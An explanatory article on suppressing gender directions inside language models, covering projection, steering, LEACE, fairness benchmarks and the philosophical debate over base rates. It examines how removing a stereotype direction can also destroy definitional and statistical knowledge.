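# When suppressing a concept direction damages a model's truthful knowledge

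## How a concept is found and suppressed inside a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. It learns to do this from human writing, and it picks up both facts and stereotypes about men and women. Engineers who want a model to stop relying on the stereotypes can, without retraining it, find the pattern of numbers inside it that varies with gender and weaken that pattern. This takes little computation and often reduces stereotyping, but it can also weaken true knowledge that depends on the same pattern.

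*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates the problem with two prompts. After "The salesperson laughed because", nothing settles whether the next word should be "he" or "she", so a model that strongly favours "he" is making a stereotyped inference, a conclusion about a person based on group membership when the evidence leaves the matter open. After "The king laughed because", "he" should be far more likely than "she", since being male is part of what "king" means. This is a definitional fact, a truth contained in a word's meaning. In both cases, a signal associated with maleness inside the model raises the probability of "he", and an engineer who removes it for the salesperson may also remove it for the king. Experiments are needed to show whether the two signals are in the same place, but there is reason to expect some overlap because both affect the choice between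 the same pronouns.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a readout step turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

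An activation is the value of such a vector at a particular layer and position while the model processes a given text. It consists of hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's stream into another's, and then a feed-forward network, whose units are the neurons, processes each position separately. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that information flows only forward through a text, so the vector for "bar" is the same in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". So the model can choose a pronoun that matches "king" after "because" only if attention has carried the gender of "king" forward to that position. Information about gender is therefore present at several positions and layers, and an engineer has to choose where to intervene.

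Most of the methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction. If an activation extends far along it, the model represents the input as very furry. A gender direction would similarly have male at one end and female at the other.

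In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every concept is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Several models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is well supported, including for gender, but Lee and colleagues add two warnings. First, studies can use the same name for different concepts. "Gender" means turning "king" into "queen" in one study and completing a sentence about a nurse in another, and a direction for the first need not be a direction for the second. Second, a concept that researchers can read off an activation may play no part in the model's output, and only an intervention can show that it does.

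Models have to represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions. The usual explanation of how they do this, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, is superposition, in which the model represents concepts as directions that are not at right angles to one another. If so, pushing activations along one direction also pushes them slightly along others.

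### Finding the direction

The simplest recipe is a difference of means. Run the model on one set of prompts about men and another about women, average the activations of each set at some layer, and subtract:

d = mean(h over male prompts) − mean(h over female prompts)

Here h is an activation, and dividing d by its length turns it into a unit vector. Features that the two sets of prompts share, such as grammar and topic, roughly cancel, but any differences between the sets remain in d, including accidental ones. For example, if the male prompts mention more surgeons, d will also partly represent surgery.

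Matched pairs give tighter control. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) feed a model pairs such as "He is" and "She is" and subtract the activations within each pair. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and take this first principal component as d. *Representation Engineering* (2023) uses a similar method with 5 to 128 pairs and scales the differences before the analysis. It then has to choose the sign of the result, because principal component analysis does not determine which end of the direction is positive.

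A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a language model's activation h from a list z, using only a few of its entries at a time. The encoder computes z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), where σ sets weak signals to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec. The list z is much longer than h, and training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of nonzero entries in z. Each entry has its own row in W_dec, which is a direction that researchers call a feature. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, so after training they have to work out what each feature stands for.

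Researchers disagree about how well sparse autoencoder features work. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Difference of means beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering with them, though plain prompting steered best of all. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that bad labels caused much of the sparse autoencoders' poor performance. When they matched features to labelled data and tuned the strength for each feature, sparse autoencoders steered almost as well as a light form of retraining, but still less well than prompting. Both steering comparisons measure how well a method adds a concept to a text, so they don't settle which method gives the best direction for removing one.

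### Three ways to suppress it

Suppression covers any intervention that reduces the influence of a concept direction. Projection removes the part of the activation that lies along d. For a d of length one:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d measures how far the activation h extends along d. Subtracting that multiple of d from h gives a new activation h′ with h′·d = 0, and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Chand and colleagues multiply the subtracted term by a strength factor, which they set to 1 for complete removal.

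Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction instead:

h′ = h + αd

The number α is the dose, and its sign determines whether the push is towards the concept or away from it. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply this formula at every layer and token position and vary the dose by concept and model.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two operations differ. Suppose d points towards male and h·d alone determines the log-odds of "he" versus "she".

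| Subject of the sentence | h·d | Chance of "he" | After projection | After adding −1 × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 3 | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Salesperson | 1 | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Nurse | −1 | 27% | 50% | 12% |

Projection removes the gender lean from "salesperson" and "nurse", but it also removes the information that a king is male. The fixed push keeps more of that information but strengthens the stereotype about nurses. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, reject a uniform push for much the same reason, that the lean differs from one input to the next. Real models are more complicated than the table, and other traces of the king's sex may survive elsewhere in the activation.

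Cyberey and colleagues tested projection on eight open chat and instruction models, using a difference of means that gives more weight to prompts with a stronger female or male lean. Their bias score is the typical gap between the probabilities of a female and a male answer. Projection reduced it from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B. The result also depended heavily on how the direction was computed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted difference of means lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.32, while the unweighted version lowered it only to 0.60.

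The lowest scores are less impressive than they look, because a score near zero suggests that the model had also stopped distinguishing men from women in sentences that state the gender outright. The prompts asked the model to name the gender that a sentence indicated. Most of the sentences originally contained words that are gendered by definition, and Cyberey and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones in only half of the dataset.

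The remaining option is to switch off neurons. A feed-forward layer adds the sum of aᵢwᵢ to the stream, where aᵢ is how active neuron i is and wᵢ is the fixed vector that it writes. Setting aᵢ to zero for a chosen set S of neurons gives:

h′ = h − Σ aᵢwᵢ, summing over the neurons in S

This removes all of wᵢ, including anything it carries besides gender, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder allows a similar operation on features. Jørgensen and Hansen hold a feature's activity at a chosen value and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Setting that value to zero gives h′ = h − z_f d_f, where z_f is the feature's activity and d_f its direction. This resembles projection, except that it doesn't change the activation when the encoder's output for the feature is zero.

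### Changing the run or changing the weights

An engineer can apply any of these formulas while the model runs. This leaves the stored weights (the numbers that training produced) unchanged, and the intervention can be on for one question and off for the next. Editing the weights makes the change permanent. The engineer can convert projection into an exactly equivalent weight edit, one layer at a time. If a layer writes Wx into the stream, replacing W with (I − ddᵀ)W makes it write Wx − (d·Wx)d, so that layer can no longer write along d. Other layers can still write along d unless the engineer edits them too.

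Limisiewicz and colleagues edit feed-forward layers in Llama models, starting about two-thirds of the way up the stack. They use a version of LEACE, a method that prevents linear predictors from recovering a concept from the activations while changing the activations as little as possible. BiasEdit, one of the methods that Chand and colleagues compare, trains small auxiliary networks to produce the weight changes.

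Studies differ as much in where they intervene in the model as in how. Chand and colleagues apply projection at the second-to-last layer in one condition and at the last five layers in another, while Cyberey and colleagues intervene at a single layer chosen by a separate test. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) treats finding a direction, selecting among candidates and applying the selected direction as separate choices that can be combined in many ways. "We projected out gender" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment, and a result from one combination may not hold for another.

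### From word lists to running models

The idea goes back to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding built from Google News. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and used the first principal component of the differences as the gender direction.

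Crowdworkers supplied 100 words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 100 that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". Sorting each word by whether it lay closer to "she" or "he" gave the expected gender for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones, so this single contrast captured both kinds of information almost equally well.

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the gender direction out of gender-neutral words only, so "nurse" lost its gender component while "queen" kept it. To separate the two kinds of word, they listed 218 gender-specific words and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 across the full vocabulary of three million. Among the top 150 analogies that the embedding produced for "she" and "he", the share that most crowdworkers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, and scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely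 changed. The researchers acknowledged that some of what they removed might be useful statistics, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

The list could protect specific words because every word had its own vector. An activation in a modern language model combines information from the whole text up to that point, so a projection at that layer removes the king's maleness along with the salesperson's unless the engineer adds something that tells them apart. Even in word embeddings, the projection only partly removed the bias. Chand and colleagues recount that Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg later showed that stereotyped words still clustered together afterward. Work on current models nonetheless uses almost the same formula.

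Experiments on the effects of suppression repeatedly use four tests. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for stereotyping across demographic groups. StereoSet pairs a context, such as "My neighbor is Hispanic", with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true statements over plausible falsehoods that many people believe. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to medicine.

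## Which associations are stereotypes and which are knowledge

The gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in word embeddings captured both definitions and stereotypes. Such a direction can carry at least four kinds of content, and a well-behaved model should treat each differently. The examples in the table are about nursing in a hypothetical country where 90% of nurses are women.

| Kind of content | Prompt or question | What a well-behaved model does |
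|---|---|---|
| Definitional fact | "The male nurse said that" | Continues with "he" |
| Particular fact | Was the nurse Florence Nightingale a woman? | Answers yes |
| Group statistic | What share of nurses here are women? | Answers about 90%, and gives the year |
| Stereotyped inference | A nurse arrived late. Was the nurse a man or a woman? | Answers that the text leaves this open |

"Nurse" has no gender by definition, so in the first row the fact comes from "male". *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark described in a later section, uses the term lexical gender for gender that is part of a word's definition. It contrasts this with social gender, such as the link between "nurse" and "she". It also counts names as factual cues, so "Mary is nice, isn't" calls for "she", but it acknowledges that a name can mislead. The line between stereotype and knowledge is therefore a little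 unclear even here. A nurse called Mary is very probably a woman, but we infer that from a convention about names, not from the meaning of "nurse".

Facts about particular people are true whether or not they are typical. Limisiewicz and colleagues give the example of answering "Maria Skłodowska-Curie" when asked for the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. They also want a chatbot to keep using a user's pronouns once the user has stated them. Florence Nightingale fits the stereotype that nurses are women, but Walt Whitman, who nursed soldiers in the American Civil War, does not. A link between nursing and women therefore helps a model with Nightingale but misleads it about Whitman. Suppressing the link could in principle make answers about Nightingale worse and answers about Whitman better, so a test of such facts needs to include both people who fit the stereotype and people who don't.

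The pronoun test from the previous section, "The nurse laughed because", is harder to classify than any row of the table. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) sorts tests of bias into three types. Descriptive tests are about the world as it is, normative tests are about what ought to happen according to some stated value, and correlation tests measure associations without specifying which of the two the output should reflect. The nurse prompt is a correlation test. Giving "she" a 90% chance matches the workforce, while giving it 50% treats men and women alike but is less well calibrated. Neither is a false statement about anyone. Limisiewicz and colleagues aim for equal probabilities, which is a reasonable choice but not one the prompt requires.

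### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a nurse phones a patient and leaves a message without a name. Always guessing that the caller was a woman would be right nine times in ten, but it would be wrong about every male nurse. What the model should do depends on the request. If the patient asks for the odds, the answer is 90%. If the patient asks whether the caller was a man or a woman, the model should reply that it can't tell from the message, which is also the kind of answer that scores well on BBQ. If the model is drafting a letter back to the nurse, it doesn't need to guess. The statistic is true in all three cases, and a model has to know it to handle them all well.

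Some false generalisations are partly true. "Nurses are women" is false as a claim about all nurses but roughly right about most. "Men don't have the patience for nursing" adds an explanation that the share of women in nursing doesn't support. A good answer confirms that most nurses are women and rejects the explanation. It is also true that many people expect a nurse to be a woman, and a model needs to know this to recognise the stereotype. Wang and colleagues argue the same about the association between women and shopping, which may be harmful but which a model has to be aware of to recognise it as a stereotype. A model that had completely lost the link between nurses and women would struggle to notice that a job advertisement relied on it.

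Statistics also apply only to a particular time and place. Veloso and Schütze note that social gender differs across times and cultures, and Wang and colleagues name a year in each of their questions about occupations, which they base on US labour data from 2017 to 2020. A model's lean towards "she" for "nurse" isn't tied to a date or country. It probably mixes many of them in the proportions found in the training text, so it is a poor substitute for any particular statistic. Removing the lean therefore need not remove what the model knows about a given year and country. Whether it does depends on how the model stores the two, which only an experiment can settle.

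In some questions of law and medicine, the correct answer treats groups differently. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by sex or religion, but Wang and colleagues point out that it has exceptions, including one for qualifications necessary to the business. A care home that wanted only female nurses for intimate care would have to argue under that exception, and a model that always called for identical treatment would get the law wrong. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two hiring questions. One is whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, and the other is whether a manager should consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. Only the diocese has a good reason to differentiate. The paper's medical example is that the incidence of some diseases varies with ancestry, so a model that refuses to mention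 the difference withholds information that a patient may need.

### Gendler's dilemma

The unnamed caller raises a question that philosophers were debating before language models existed, which is whether it is irrational to set aside a true group statistic when judging a member of the group. Tamar Szabó Gendler (2011) argued in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* that people in an unequal society face a dilemma over this. The paper opens with a manual that teaches CIA analysts to avoid common errors about probability, such as neglecting base rates (how frequent a trait is in a population).

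Gendler's argument is roughly that groups in an unequal society differ in how often their members have certain traits or hold certain jobs, and good reasoning takes these frequencies into account. But people who have absorbed them also form associations automatically, including some they reject on reflection. People in such a society must therefore either remain ignorant of true base rates or learn them and use mental effort to hold the associations back. Gendler calls this "the sad conclusion", because such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

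Groups do differ in many traits, including who works as a nurse, but that isn't enough to support the argument. A judgement about one person should use the rate for the group that fits that person best, and a rate for all nurses may be wrong for nurses in the army or on a psychiatric ward. Recorded rates can also mislead. Gendler gives the example of crime, where arrest figures partly reflect whom the police choose to stop.

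Probability theory supports the premise that good reasoning uses base rates, but how much a base rate matters depends on the other evidence. Suppose the unnamed caller had a deep voice, which is 20 times as likely in a man as in a woman. Starting from nine women to one man, the odds become 9 to 20, or a 31% chance that the caller was a woman. Someone who ignored the base rate and started from even odds would get 5%. Both would conclude that the caller was probably a man, but the second person would be too sure of it. If the caller had mentioned being a father, the base rate would hardly matter.

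Katherine Puddifoot (2019) describes a supposed drawback of egalitarian judgement, that it fails to reflect how traits are distributed across a population, and considers what the resulting dilemma means for health professionals. In earlier work, Puddifoot argued that the ethical choice is often also the more accurate one, because automatic stereotyping can distort a judgement even when the stereotype reflects reality. The barrister Alexandra Wilson, who is Black, has described being repeatedly mistaken for a defendant. Black barristers are underrepresented in the United Kingdom, but people who relied on that association misjudged someone whose role they could have checked. Puddifoot's argument is strong wherever better evidence about the individual is available, but weaker where there is none, and in medicine, where a clinician who disregards how common a disease is in the patient's group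 may miss it.

The remaining premise, that knowing the base rates brings the associations with it, has some experimental support. Joshua Correll and colleagues found in 2002 that people's implicit racial bias correlated with what they thought most white Americans believed, but not with the beliefs they reported holding themselves. But it may be possible to break the link. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that the mind does not activate everything it has encoded, and that people can arrange their surroundings so that biasing information stays inactive. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* objects that Gendler and the philosopher Andy Egan treat the ease with which stereotypes come to mind as fixed, when a commitment to fairness can change it. If these replies are right, a person can keep the knowledge and avoid some of the disadvantages of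 having it, although arranging one's surroundings or habits takes some effort too.

Another way out is moral encroachment, the view that moral stakes raise the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief. Suppose 80% of the women in scrubs at some hospital are nurses. A visitor who takes a female surgeon for a nurse insults her, so 80% may be too little to justify the belief, even though it would be plenty for a belief about which shelf holds the bandages. A visitor who doesn't form the belief is then both rational and equitable. The obvious objection is that an insult is not evidence about whether the belief is true. The visitor can also still think that a woman in scrubs is 80% likely to be a nurse, and Gendler's conclusion covers behaviour, which can follow from that probability alone. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* addresses the sad conclusion directly and promises "good news"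 about it, so philosophers still dispute the matter.

Language models face a closely similar dilemma. Erasing a gender direction is like failing to take in the base rates, while keeping the knowledge and controlling when it affects an answer is like holding the associations back. Models don't tire as people do, so the second option may be easier for them if the engineer can find a control that distinguishes the cases. Moral encroachment suggests that this control should leave the model's probability estimate unchanged but require more evidence before the model asserts anything about an individual.

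### Scoring models on when groups differ

Wang and colleagues use the term difference awareness for the ability to recognise that groups differ where the difference matters. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 favoured models that ignore group differences. Only three benchmarks both required difference awareness and specified the question fully. Wang and colleagues therefore built eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike.

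Four of the sets are descriptive and cover religion by country, occupations, US law, and asylum claims. The occupation questions ask, for instance, which group is overrepresented by more than 10% in a given job, with "neither" as an option. The other four are normative and cover harmful assumptions, offensive phrases, affirmative action, and cultural appropriation. Each of these depends on an explicitly stated value.

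Two scores summarise the answers. On questions where the groups differ, let A be the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C the number of times it answers that there is no difference. On questions where the groups don't differ, let D and E be the number of times the model picks each group.

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

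DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model identifies, and CtxtAware penalises the model for finding differences where there are none. Random guessing scores one third on both. A model that picked the right group in all 1,000 questions with a difference, but also picked a group in all 1,000 without one, would score 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on BBQ and on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan. They rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. Models with higher MMLU scores did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

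The test most relevant to suppression used four prompts that other researchers had designed to reduce bias, one of which said that taking protected characteristics into account was illegal. In three of the larger models, the prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every comparison. The drop was bigger on normative questions, but it also occurred on factual ones. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was once the prompt was added. The asylum questions were an exception. Prompts that encouraged the model to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

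This experiment shows that general pressure towards equal treatment can make a model reverse a correct group statistic. That is evidence against the idea that arranging a model's context can keep biasing information inactive without reducing accuracy, at least when the arrangement is a single blanket instruction. The experiment changed the instructions, not the activations, so it doesn't show that suppressing a direction has the same effect.

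A model may have the relevant knowledge and still answer wrongly. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a question called for distinguishing between the groups before answering it. On the four normative sets, this method had the best DiffAware score of five methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and set.

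The result is less impressive than it sounds, because DiffAware does not penalize a model for distinguishing between groups in every question. In the first step, Llama-3-8B labeled at least 98.9% of the questions in every set as ones where the groups should be distinguished, when the correct share was 50%. GPT-5.6 Luna's share ranged from 11% on cultural appropriation to 97% on affirmative action. On two of the four sets, giving the models deliberately wrong first-step labels hardly changed their final scores.

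Zhang and colleagues also used the affirmative-action questions to test the effect of switching off neurons in seven open models. Switching off the 100 neurons per layer that responded most strongly to a "difference" label lowered DiffAware by 17% on average. Switching off the neurons for equal treatment lowered correct answers on the equal-treatment questions by 35%, and switching off random neurons had a much smaller effect. This suggests that treating groups differently and treating them equally depend on partly different neurons. But the researchers chose the neurons separately for each question, so they did not identify a fixed set that an engineer could remove or protect.

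Models can also make the opposite error, treating group differences as relevant when they are not. Pan and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge whether answering a question correctly required recognising a difference between groups. Yes was the right answer for about half of the 1,624 prompts, but the model answered yes to 88.6% of them. Training it on a stronger model's explanations and then repairing harmful outputs raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6% on prompts that called for equal treatment and stayed at about 65% on prompts with a real difference.

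Before the repair stage, the model correctly judged that the diocese could legally prefer Catholics, but its explanation added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A score based only on the yes-or-no answer would miss this false generalisation. The repair stage retrained the model on safer explanations, which led to 72.6% fewer cases in which explanations had become more harmful.

Small differences in these scores may mean little. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that across 22 combinations of prompts, Qwen3 30B's DiffAware score ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 on occupations and from 0.44 to 0.55 on law. If a study suppresses a direction and reports a five-point drop on one wording, the wording could account for the drop.

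### Fact-or-Fair and its trade-off

*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests both whether models know group statistics and whether they stereotype individuals. It uses 19 US statistics, such as unemployment, crime and life expectancy, broken down by gender, race or both. Objective questions ask which group has the highest or lowest rate. Subjective questions describe a scene and give only each person's name, age, gender and race. In one, a security guard wonders which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. A model should show no preference between groups on the subjective questions.

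Huang and colleagues score the objective questions by accuracy. Their fairness score for the subjective ones combines entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the groups, with a measure of how similar its answers are when the question asks for the highest rate and when it asks for the lowest. All scores here are out of 100.

| Model | Facts about gender | Facts about race | Fairness on gender | Fairness on race |
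|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 54.6 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2 90B | 96.7 | 47.2 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.4 | 39.8 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| DALL-E 3 (images) | 58.4 | 30.3 | 96.4 | 84.9 |

There are only 30 distinct factual questions about gender, so the gap between GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.2 is tiny. The gap between gender and race is real, though part of it comes from the number of options, because guessing is right 50% of the time with two genders and 25% of the time with four racial groups.

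Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy and fairness trade off. If a model answers a question with k options correctly a fraction a of the time, its entropy is highest when it spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other k − 1 options. That gives an upper limit, on a scale from 0 to 1, of:

g(a) = −a log_k(a) − (1 − a) log_k((1 − a)/(k − 1))

With two options, 50% accuracy allows an entropy of 1, 90% accuracy allows at most 0.47, and perfect accuracy requires an entropy of 0. The proof is correct, but it applies only when someone scores the same questions for both accuracy and evenness, and each question has one right answer. It doesn't rule out a model being accurate when asked for a statistic and even-handed when asked about a person. GPT-4o came close to doing both on gender.

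Another of their experiments, which is relevant to the unnamed caller, stated which groups had the highest and lowest rates before asking a subjective question. The models applied the statistic to individuals. For questions about the highest rate, GPT-4o picked a person of the matching gender 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and of the matching race 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. These models had the facts and could be even-handed, but stating a true statistic before a question about a person was enough to shift their answers.

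An intervention that destroyed a model's knowledge of gender statistics could leave its fairness score unchanged or even improve it, and the loss would show up only on the objective questions. A model that always answered "male" would get a perfect fairness score, because its answers for the highest and lowest rates would be identical. Random answers would also score perfectly.

### Naming the knowledge to keep

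Suppose an engineer suppresses a gender direction in a model. The model then gives "she" a 50% chance after "The nurse laughed because" and still continues "The male nurse said that" with "he", but it now answers "no" when asked whether women are overrepresented in nursing. That wrong answer counts as damage only if the engineer wanted to preserve group statistics as well as definitional facts, so the measurements alone can't show whether the intervention succeeded.

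Existing tests implicitly treat some associations as stereotypes and others as knowledge. None of Wang and colleagues' eight sets covers definitional facts or facts about named people, so a model could lose the fact that kings are male without scoring lower on any of them. They also advise against averaging scores across the sets, because the sets are based on different values.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the choice explicit in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if the response needs the demographic information, or "agnostic" if either is acceptable. The agnostic label suits the nurse's pronoun, where an even split and a match to the workforce are both defensible. Demir and colleagues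 describe such labels as contestable normative claims, and they plan to release the pairs without their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting the rubrics as ground truth.

Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge that an intervention was meant to leave intact, so an engineer can't identify it without first listing that knowledge. The list can reasonably begin with definitions, named people and dated statistics, because facts are easier to agree on than values.

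## Why removing a direction can remove facts

After listing the knowledge to keep, an engineer still has to find an intervention that preserves it. Projection removes everything along a concept direction, whether it comes from a stereotype or a fact. A better calculation can avoid some of the resulting loss. The rest comes from correlations in the data, and no linear method that removes the concept completely can avoid it.

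### Two signals at an angle

Suppose two signals make up part of an activation:

h = s·u + f·v

Here s measures how strongly stereotypes suggest that a person is male, and f measures how strongly definitions and stated facts do. The stereotype signal lies along the unit vector u, and the fact signal lies along the unit vector v. These vectors are about 37 degrees apart, so u·v = 0.8. A later part of the model reads the fact signal by taking the dot product h·v, which equals f + 0.8s, so the reading includes some of the stereotype signal even before any direction is removed.

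Now project out u. Since h·u = s + 0.8f, the result is:

h′ = h − (h·u)u = f(v − 0.8u)

h′·v = f(1 − 0.8²) = 0.36f

The reading no longer contains the stereotype, but it has also lost 64% of the fact, because most of v points the same way as u. The table gives readings for some invented values of s and f. Its last column is for LEACE, the erasure method that Limisiewicz and colleagues adapted for their weight edits.

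| Person | s | f | Reading before | After projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurse | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| King | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Male nurse | −1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 2 |

If the reading sets the log-odds of "he" versus "she", projection lowers the chance of "he" for the king from 88% to 67%.

The fact is still in the activation, only smaller. A reader that multiplied its result by 1/0.36, or about 2.8, would recover f exactly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a general version of this. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear reader retrained afterwards makes the same predictions with either, provided the training doesn't penalise large weights. But engineers who suppress a direction in a language model don't usually retrain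 its later layers, which still treat a reading of 0.72 as weak evidence.

### How LEACE avoids this loss

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to erase a concept linearly with the least change to the activations. Let z be a label for the concept, such as a stereotype score, and let P be the matrix that transforms the activations. If h has a mean of zero, the problem is:

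minimise E‖Ph − h‖² subject to Cov(Ph, z) = 0

The method minimizes the average squared distance that the activations move, while ensuring that no coordinate of the new activation covaries with the label. Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to stop every linear predictor from beating a constant guess. When the label sorts texts into classes, such as male and female, the condition means that every class has the same average activation.

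The constraint determines which directions P must delete, but not where P should send everything else. An ordinary projection moves each activation at right angles to the line or plane it lands on, which is only one of the options. The best option has a closed form, so an engineer can compute it directly:

P = I − W⁺QW

W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. W⁺ reverses the whitening. Q is the ordinary projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the concept label. The formula whitens the activation, picks out the part that covaries with the label, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original activation.

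In the example, let s and f be uncorrelated with a variance of one each, and let the label be s. The covariance between h and s is then u, so LEACE has to delete u, as the projection did. But u and v carry uncorrelated signals, so whitening turns them to right angles, and deleting one no longer affects the other. Back in the original coordinates:

Ph = f·v

The reading is now f, with no loss. For the male nurse, it improves from 1.2 to 2 because the stereotype had been lowering it.

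LEACE also moves the activations less than an ordinary projection does, by an average squared distance of 1 instead of 1.64. An ordinary projection moves each activation to the nearest point on its target line, but LEACE uses a different line, the one along v, which is closer to the activations on average.

The loss in the example came from the angle between the two directions. LEACE can avoid this loss if the signals vary independently and the engineer can label one without the other.

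Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model. Erasing gender lowered a classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The gap can widen again because LEACE makes linear scores equal for men and women on average across all the biographies, not within each profession.

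### The loss that remains

Suppose now that the fact correlates with the concept that the engineer erases. Give f and z a mean of zero and a variance of one, and call their correlation ρ. Linear regression splits f into a part that z predicts and a remainder, e, which has a variance of one and is uncorrelated with z:

f = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·e

Let g be any linear reading of the activation that is uncorrelated with z, also with a variance of one. Then:

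corr(g, f) = ρ·Cov(g, z) + √(1 − ρ²)·Cov(g, e) ≤ √(1 − ρ²)

The first term is zero because g is uncorrelated with z, and Cov(g, e) can't exceed one because g and e both have a variance of one. So no linear reading that is uncorrelated with the concept can have a correlation above √(1 − ρ²) with the fact. A weak correlation between the concept and the fact lowers this limit only slightly, to 0.95 when ρ is 0.3, but the limit falls to 0.6 when ρ is 0.8 and to 0.31 when ρ is 0.95.

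The cosine of 0.8 between u and v describes how the model arranges its directions, and LEACE can compensate for it. The correlation of 0.8 between f and z is a different quantity. It is a property of the data, and it limits every linear eraser.

The ceiling applies to complete erasure at one layer. It limits an average over a dataset, so it doesn't determine what happens to any particular fact. Removing only part of the concept removes less factual information. The value of ρ also depends on the texts used to fit the eraser. If they are chosen so that definitional gender and stereotypes are unrelated, ρ is zero and the ceiling disappears, but the guarantee of erasure then holds only for similar texts.

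LEACE is optimal for the label it is given, but it can do serious damage if that label mixes the stereotype with the fact. Suppose the label in the example is overall gender, s + f, which mixes definitions and stereotypes as Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction did. The label's correlation with f is 0.71 even though s and f are unrelated, and LEACE now leaves a reading of 0.1(f − s). The king's reading falls from 2 to 0.2, which is worse than after the first projection, and a faint reversed stereotype remains.

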